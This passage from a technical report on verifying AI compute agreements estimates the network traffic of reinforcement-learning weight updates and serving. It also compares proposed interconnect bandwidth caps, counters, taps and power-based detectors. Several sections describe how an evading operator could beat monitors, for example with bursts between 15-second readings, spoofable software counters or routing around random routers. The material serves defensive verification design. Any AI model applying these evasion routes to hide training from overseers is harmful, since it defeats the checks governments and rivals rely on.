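One step of reinforcement learning changes very few of the weights that the generating machines use. Training programs usually keep a 32-bit version of each weight, but the generating machines use a 16-bit version with only about three significant decimal digits. Most updates are too small to change the rounded number. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that each step changed more than 99 per cent of the 32-bit weights but only 0.6 to 0.7 per cent of the 16-bit ones. Jiang and colleagues measured 0.6 to 1.2 per cent in six other models.

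The training machines can therefore send a list of changed positions and their new values, and the generating machines end up with exactly the same weights as after a full transfer. Hu and colleagues made updates about 60 to 101 times smaller this way for models with 8 to 671 billion weights. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports updates about 79 times smaller. Jiang and colleagues tested a higher rate of change, 3 per cent, and still reduced a 247 GB update to 5.9 GB, or 2.4 per cent of its original size.

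The next table applies that 2.4 per cent to several cases, assuming 32 GPUs per copy except in Yao and He's run. The last column is calculated, because these runs did not use this method. The Kimi K2 row assumes separate generating machines and a 3.9-hour step, which follows from the 12,202 seconds of generation that Jiang and colleagues cite.

| Case | Full update | Interval | Received per GPU, full weights | Received per GPU, changes only |
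|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and He's run | 260 GB | 22 minutes | 24 MB/s | 0.6 MB/s |
| ByteDance's production runs | 1 TB | 5–30 minutes | 17–104 MB/s | 0.4–2.5 MB/s |
| Kimi K2 | 2 TB | 3.9 hours | 4.5 MB/s | 0.1 MB/s |

When only the changes to the weights are sent, the generating machines receive about as much data as a service that handles images, so total volume would not distinguish the two. Full updates are easier to notice, but an inspector could mistake them for low-communication pretraining, which sends 0.5 to 11 MB/s per GPU. Full updates still produce at most a tenth of the traffic of conventional pretraining.

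The direction of traffic provides some further evidence. In Yao and He's run, the generating GPUs received over 20 times as much data as they sent, an imbalance not seen in machines that exchange gradients. The imbalance can disappear when traffic is measured at a single server, because generating machines may also pass new weights on to each other, as they do in ByteDance's system.

How much a cap would slow these runs depends heavily on the limit and the size of each update. At Lucid Computing's 125 MB/s per rack, sending a full 2 TB update for Kimi K2 would take 4.4 hours, longer than the training step itself, which takes nearly four. Sending only the 48 GB of changes would take about six minutes, a small delay. At Scher and Thiergart's limit of 125 KB/s, the same 48 GB would take more than four days. The stricter limit would therefore slow this kind of training a great deal, while the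 looser one would mainly affect the training machines, and only if they occupied more than one pod.

### Generating training data on serving machines

Some companies already run both kinds of work on the same chips. Gao and colleagues, who include researchers at Alibaba, propose generating rollouts with the idle capacity of GPUs that serve users. Each GPU holds both the public model and the model in training, and users' requests take priority. The training and serving clusters may be in different data centres with only 10 to 200 Gb/s between them, so the system sends only the weights that have changed. In tests with models of up to 32 billion weights, an update took less than 20 seconds over a 20 Gb/s connection. The serving GPUs' total traffic combines ordinary requests, rollouts and weight updates.

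The coding company Cursor used an outside inference provider, Fireworks AI, to generate rollouts for its Composer 2 model. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the training cluster uploaded the changed weights to cloud storage after every step, and that inference clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded them. The model has a trillion weights, but each update was only "a handful of gigabytes". These updates produced traffic outside the training site, which pretraining inside one data centre would not do.

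Cursor also trains models on its users' reactions. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe the training loop in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. The company releases a new version, records which suggestions users accept, and trains on the results. Releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

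The company later applied a similar method to Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle takes about five hours to collect billions of tokens from users' interactions, update the weights, test the new version and release it. For a trillion-weight model at one byte per weight, a full reload every five hours would average 1.7 MB/s per GPU with 32 GPUs per copy. The training data adds very little, because 10 billion tokens at four bytes each would average about 2 MB/s for the entire service.

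In this arrangement the rollouts are the answers that paying users requested, so generating them takes no extra computing power or request traffic. A byte counter on the serving machines could register new weights arriving every few hours, but the reading would be the same for an ordinary service that reloads its model that often.

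## Measuring a running cluster and setting a limit

The size of each flow depends on schedulers, number formats and cache hit rates that usually only the operator knows. To find out whether a particular cluster would stay under a limit, someone has to count the bytes it sends over the network.

### The procedure

The first step is to list every link that crosses the boundary. A 72-GPU rack of NVIDIA's GB200 design has six network cards in each of its 18 trays, so 108 cards can carry data across its edge, and management ports add more links. Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured traffic only on each server's main Ethernet card and on the connections inside the server. That was enough for a test in which they knew where the data would go, but they say a complete monitor would cover every physical card and the management networks. Cankaya points out that some data centres keep storage, management and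 GPU networks separate, while others run some of them through shared switches. An inspector therefore has to follow the cables and not just rely on a diagram of the intended layout. Lucid Computing also proposes having inspectors open the machines to look for undeclared network parts, especially wireless ones.

The next step is to record the bytes in each direction and divide them by flow. A counter gives only a total, but the operator's software can log when it sends a KV cache or loads a model, and network addresses show which machines took part. Traffic that can't be matched to a known flow deserves the most attention. If the known flows out of a prefill pod add up to 0.9 GB/s per GPU and the counters show 1 GB/s, the unexplained 0.1 GB/s is only a tenth of the total, but it is about nine times what Decoupled DiLoCo would send in the Llama example.

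The recording should last at least a week and include the busiest hour, a restart after a failure and a change of model. If no model change is due that week, the operator can schedule one. Operators that move servers between inference and research at night, as DeepSeek does, should record those moves too.

The operator should then run a training job of known size on the same machines to check both the counters and the comparison between training and inference traffic. If two copies of a model with 8 billion weights exchange 16-bit gradients, each should send 16 GB per step. A reading of 8 GB would suggest that the counters are missing half of the links. A second job should use low-communication training with compressed updates, because almost any limit looks effective against conventional training.

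Finally, a report should give the median, the 99th percentile and the maximum traffic rate for windows of a second, a minute and an hour, separately for each pod and direction, because a pod with a low average can still exceed a cap. Lucid Computing's cap of 125 MB/s, for example, is an average over 60 seconds, so it permits 7.5 GB per minute. The KV cache for one prompt of 32,768 tokens to Llama 3.1 70B is 10.7 GB. A pod that sent one such cache per hour would average 3 MB/s, about a fortieth of the cap, but would still exceed the cap once an hour.

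These figures also help in choosing the time window for the limit. An hourly allowance of 450 GB would let this pod send its cache at full speed without giving an evader more bytes per hour than the one-minute rule does. The total number of bytes is the main constraint on low-communication training.

### What each kind of counter can establish

Software on the operator's own machines is the cheapest option and the best at labelling flows. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a simple monitor and limiter would take a couple of person-weeks to deploy. But they call their own version "trivially spoofable", because the operator controls both the measurement and the report. Under their protocol, the operator vouches that the monitor covers all links between servers and that nobody has altered the figures. Security hardware in the server could sign the reports to strengthen that promise.

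Software counters can also be wrong even when everyone is honest. Large clusters usually move data by RDMA, in which the network card reads and writes memory without involving the operating system, so a counter in the operating system can miss this traffic entirely. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test did not have this problem because their servers used ordinary Ethernet without RDMA between GPUs.

Counters in the network card do record RDMA traffic, and they respond almost immediately. They can overcount if data copied within a server also passes through the card, as it does in DeepSeek's servers. The card belongs to the operator, so its readings need the same protection from tampering.

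Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor took a reading every 15 seconds. A reading of the current rate can miss traffic sent between readings. On their 12.5 GB/s link, two servers could send each other 32 GB in under three seconds and stop before the next reading. They acknowledge that an evader could hide from their rate alert this way. A running total would capture that traffic, because the difference between two readings includes everything sent in between, but it wouldn't show how the rate changed during that time.

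Their second alert uses a running total and goes off at 2 GB per hour, which averages 0.56 MB/s and is therefore stricter than their limit of 1 MB/s. It would still let through about nine updates per hour for a model with 8 billion weights if the evader used Covenant-72B's compression method. A hard limit on the link slows the data whether or not anyone samples the traffic.

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable for a verifier to examine. The operator cannot change the tap's count by altering software on the servers, which makes it the strongest of the three for an agreement between rivals. But taps on the links between racks miss traffic that stays within a rack. The links inside current racks are mostly copper, and the simple optical splitters used on fibre do not work on copper. Cankaya expects tapping copper to need cooperation from hardware manufacturers and at least a year of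 preparation.

Cankaya estimates that taps at the edge of the site would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's cost, taps on the storage network about 0.3 to 0.5 per cent, and taps on the optical links between GPUs about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent.

A bandwidth limit needs only a byte count, so the device can be simple. Lucid Computing suggests that two rival parties could each put their own limiter on the same cable. A tap that also stores a digital fingerprint of each packet would let a verifier check later whether a supposed KV cache really was one, but this is harder at full speed. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes tests on a 400 Gb/s link. A server with 32 processor cores kept up when packets held 1,500 bytes or more, but lost some of the traffic at 512 bytes or fewer. The processor built into a BlueField-3 network card handled only about 162 Gb/s. Some current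 links run at 800 Gb/s. The tap should therefore count bytes before fingerprinting packets, so that lost packets still appear in the total.

### Power and chip activity as cross-checks

An interconnect limit cannot detect training that stays inside one pod, but a power meter might. Training alternates between computation and gradient exchange, so the building's power draw rises and falls with each step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method that follows this rhythm even when its speed drifts. In simulated five-minute recordings, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The meter must take at least two readings per second.

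They also simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded. The strongest version hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small training experiments, hiding the rhythm took 93 to 267 per cent more computation to reach the same result.

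The method detects a regular cycle, so it also flags other work with a similar cycle. The simulated training runs took about one step per second, and the method searched for 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second. Llama 3.1 405B took about 6.2 seconds per step and DeepSeek-V3 19.9 seconds, so a verifier would have to search for much slower cycles too.

Measurements closer to the chip are also accurate. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fast probe on a GPU's power cable separated training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* reports 98.2 per cent accuracy for a classifier that uses nine of the GPU's built-in measurements, such as temperature, power and memory use, taken once per second. Its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest disguised workloads. The classifier depends on hardware that stops the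 operator from falsifying the readings.

Even a low error rate causes many false alarms in a cluster that is large or measured often. The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the workloads that were not training. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 300 GPUs in a cluster with 10,000 GPUs serving users. A power meter with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate per five-minute recording would raise about three false alarms a day. Cankaya warns in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a violation, but that excusing every fault would let a cheater pass off violations as faults. The proposed solution is for both sides to agree in advance on a series of increasingly detailed investigations.

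An unexplained rise in traffic on the same links where the power meter shows a rhythm typical of training is much stronger evidence than either signal alone.

### The three proposed limits

| Proposal | Limit | Boundary | Per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 125 KB/s | pod of 128 GPUs | 1 KB/s |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 1 MB/s | server with 2 GPUs | 500 KB/s |
| Lucid Computing | 125 MB/s | rack of 72 GPUs | 1.7 MB/s |

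The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest, or nearly 1,800 times per GPU. Part of the reason is that the proposals started from opposite ends. Scher and Thiergart worked down from the traffic of low-communication training and arrived at about 1.5 times the 85 KB/s that they thought a pod needed for inference. Lucid Computing worked up from the heaviest inference it considered legitimate, 60 MB/s, and roughly doubled it. Four differences account for the factor of a thousand between them:

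- about 11 times as many prompt tokens per second, mainly because of newer chips
- about 6 times as many bytes per token, because Lucid Computing counted text and web overhead instead of token numbers
- about 11 times as much data again for prompts with many images
- about 1.4 times as much headroom

Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose their limit by looking at graphs from their four GPUs. They say this is not an accurate way to set a threshold, and they would prefer to calculate limits without running every workload.

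The next table shows how much each per-GPU limit would slow the training methods in the Llama example if it applied to that example's pods. The table assumes that a model copy fits inside the boundary and that the chips keep computing while data moves.

| Training method | Traffic per GPU | Scher and Thiergart | Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Lucid Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 1 GB/s | 1,000,000 times | 2,000 times | 600 times |
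| Decoupled DiLoCo's settings | 11 MB/s | 11,000 times | 22 times | 6 times |
| Covenant-72B's settings, uploads only | 0.5 MB/s | 500 times | none | none |

Only the strictest limit reliably stops low-communication training, and it is too low for current text services on new chips. Lucid Computing avoids this conflict by trying only to prevent the training of models much larger than those a rack can serve. It does not claim to prevent training a model that fits in one rack, or fine-tuning or reinforcement learning there.

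### How the cap determines the slowdown

Lucid Computing considers an evader who wants to train a model with 60 trillion weights, ten times the size of the largest model that a rack is supposed to serve. Training it takes about 480 TB of memory. A rack has 30.5 TB, including both GPU and ordinary memory, so each copy of the model needs 16 racks, and activations have to pass between the racks for every token.

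The random router makes this worse. An evader who wants to deliver activations to the racks holding the next group of layers will reach one of them in only about one attempt in 16. For each token:

- 15 internal boundaries × 2 directions × 8 KB, after fourfold compression = 246 KB
- 246 KB × 15.7 attempts on average = 3.9 MB

Without a cap, each rack could train on 12,000 tokens per second:

- 12,000 tokens/s × 3.9 MB = 46 GB/s
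- 46 GB/s ÷ 125 MB/s = a slowdown of about 370 times

Lucid Computing rounds this down to at least 350. It made several assumptions that favour the evader, such as perfect overlap of communication and computation. However, it prepared the analysis with an AI research tool and has not yet built the system or let anyone attack it. It says the figure could fall to about 140 if two unproven improvements in training both worked.

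The slowdown depends strongly on the size of the forbidden model. By the same formula, a model only twice the size of the largest permitted one would need four racks per copy and train about 75 times slower, if its lists of activations were equally long.

The slowdown also depends on the router. If the evader could send data straight to the right rack, the slowdown would be about 24 times instead of 370. An operator could do this by filling all the racks behind one router with the same group of layers. Lucid Computing therefore wants auditors to assign racks to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly. After each reshuffle, moving the training data back into place would take 30 to 70 hours per rack.

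### What separated serving would do to the cap

The slowdown is inversely proportional to the cap, so any flow that forces the cap upwards weakens the whole design. As an illustration, suppose an operator uses a 72-GPU rack only for prefill and sends the KV caches to decode machines in other racks. Moonshot's hybrid model produces about 3.2 Gb/s of cache for every eight GPUs, according to *Prefill-as-a-Service*:

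- 9 groups of 8 GPUs × 3.2 Gb/s = about 29 Gb/s, or 3.6 GB/s
- 29 Gb/s ÷ Lucid Computing's 1 Gb/s = a cap 29 times higher
- 350 ÷ 29 = a slowdown of about 12 times

Without any limits, Lucid Computing's reference training run would need about 110 racks for a year. An evader with 1,000 racks would need about 41 years at the original 370-fold slowdown, but only 16 months at a 12-fold slowdown.

This calculation combines figures from different systems. The cache rate comes from H200 chips, and the newer GPUs in the rack would produce caches faster. The calculation also assumes a constant supply of prompts with 32,000 new tokens each. Quiet periods would lower the average, but the cap has to allow for busy ones, with some headroom. The choice of model matters more than any of these factors. For MiniMax-M2.5, which uses conventional attention, the same rack would send about 540 Gb/s, and a cap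 that high would not slow the forbidden training.

The illustration also assumes that every cache reaches a decode rack through the random router. If the operator needed direct links between chosen racks, the evader could use them too. Random routing would then provide no benefit, and the remaining twelvefold slowdown would disappear.

Separate limits for each direction would help somewhat. Prefill racks mostly send caches and decode racks mostly receive them, while training needs to both send and receive data. The verifier could raise only the outgoing limit on prefill racks and only the incoming limit on decode racks. By Lucid Computing's formula, an evader who used only the decode racks would then be slowed by a factor of about 24 instead of 12.

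### Keeping heavy flows inside the pod

The alternative is to leave the cap low and change how the model is served. An operator can run prefill and decode in the same rack, so that the KV cache travels over the rack's internal links. This is easy for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, but not for Lucid Computing's reference model, which has 6 trillion weights at one byte each. Separate prefill and decode machines each need a copy of the weights, and two copies fill 12 of the 13.5 TB of GPU memory in a GB200 rack. That leaves 1.5 TB for users' caches, compared with 7.5 TB if both phases share one copy. For that model, the operator would probably have to run both phases on the same chips and accept that new prompts slow down answers in progress.

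Keeping prefill and decode together also means giving up some specialised hardware. Moonshot calculated that sending long prompts to a separate cluster of faster chips raised throughput by 54 per cent over a cluster of only the slower ones. Much of this gain came from buying more expensive chips, and at equal cost it was about 15 per cent. Both arrangements separated prefill from decode, so the 15 per cent comes from using two kinds of chips in different places. An operator without this mix would pay roughly 15 per cent more for the same output.

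Confining expert traffic to one rack seems to sacrifice little output per dollar. Choi and colleagues modelled DeepSeek-V3 on groups of 64 and 256 chips. When users received 10 to 25 tokens per second, the larger groups produced less output per dollar, because communication took longer and computation became no more efficient. At 67 tokens per second, some of the larger groups did substantially better. Each chip in those groups held one expert per layer instead of four, so it had fewer weights to read. A rack-sized pod would therefore mainly affect services that sell very fast responses. Operators with older 8-GPU servers would need a boundary around many servers, as in Scher and Thiergart's pod.

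Lucid Computing also requires tools to run outside the pod. To search the web or run code, a model writes a request in a fixed format. A program outside the pod executes the request and sends the result back as a new prompt. Lucid Computing expects this to need only modest changes for text generation and similar services, but it would disrupt work that involves debugging, unusual software or direct access to databases.

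Random routing probably adds the most overhead, because it prevents racks from reusing the caches of earlier prompts. Lucid Computing allowed for the extra bandwidth and concluded that a compliant operator should not notice the cap. But the extra computation from losing that reuse could be large.

DeepSeek's service, with 56.3 per cent of incoming tokens from caches, occupied about 95 servers for prefill and 131 for decode. Without any reuse, and if prefill time is proportional to the number of new tokens:

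- 95 servers ÷ (1 − 0.563) = about 217 servers for prefill
- 217 + 131 = 348 servers in total, 54 per cent more than before

The increase in prefill work would be larger for agents. In Microsoft's Deep Research service, where caches supplied 80 per cent of the context, prefill would require about five times as much work. For the median coding-agent call in Yoon and Yu's data, prefill would process about 60 times as many tokens.

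Choosing a random rack for each new conversation and then staying with it would not stop an evader, who could open conversations until one reached the right rack and then use it to send data. Shared caches outside the pods would not work either, because loading them would exceed the cap. An operator therefore has to choose between efficient service for agents and the sixteenfold extra slowdown that the random router provides.

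Loading models needs its own channel, since an 805 GB model would take 1.8 hours under Lucid Computing's cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that the weights could first go to a server the verifier trusts, which would confirm that they belong to a permitted model before passing them on. Ignoring occasional bursts would be easier but would let an evader distribute updated weights during training. The channel should carry data only into the cluster, and the verifier should record how often the operator uses it. A company that updates its model every few hours, as Cursor does, would need quick approval or have to train less often.

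### Would AI companies accept this?

The best argument that they would is that the main alternative, recomputing samples of the work, would expose far more of their secrets. Lucid Computing notes that recomputation might also force developers to redesign their software so that repeated calculations give identical results. Companies also have their own reasons to keep heavy traffic inside racks and to limit outgoing data, as Anthropic does. Under an agreement, competitors would also face similar burdens.

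The required taps and limiters are also cheap. They easily meet the condition in the system overview, where Cankaya expects that a verification system would have to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent, to be politically and commercially acceptable.

Lost output is a bigger obstacle. If companies judged it by the same standard, a 15 per cent cost increase would already be too much and a 54 per cent increase far too much. Companies whose income depends on agents would have the most to lose. A limiter that failed or wrongly cut off traffic would also quickly become expensive, since a unit of 256 GPUs can earn about $100,000 a day by Cankaya's estimate.

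Companies would also lose flexibility. They use many chips for experiments, which may resemble neither production serving nor large training runs, and they move chips between uses as demand changes. They could no longer do this with a large part of their equipment if those racks could only serve finished models. Companies might also worry about later phases, because Lucid Computing presents its design as a first step before full taps and recomputation.

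A cap at the edge of each rack, without random routing, therefore seems to be the version companies are most likely to accept voluntarily. It would keep conversations and their caches on the same rack and suit the way new hardware works. It would also be much weaker, slowing a model ten times the permitted size by a calculated factor of about 24. Companies would probably accept random routing only if a government required it, or for services such as translation and classification, where each request is independent and little cache would be lost.
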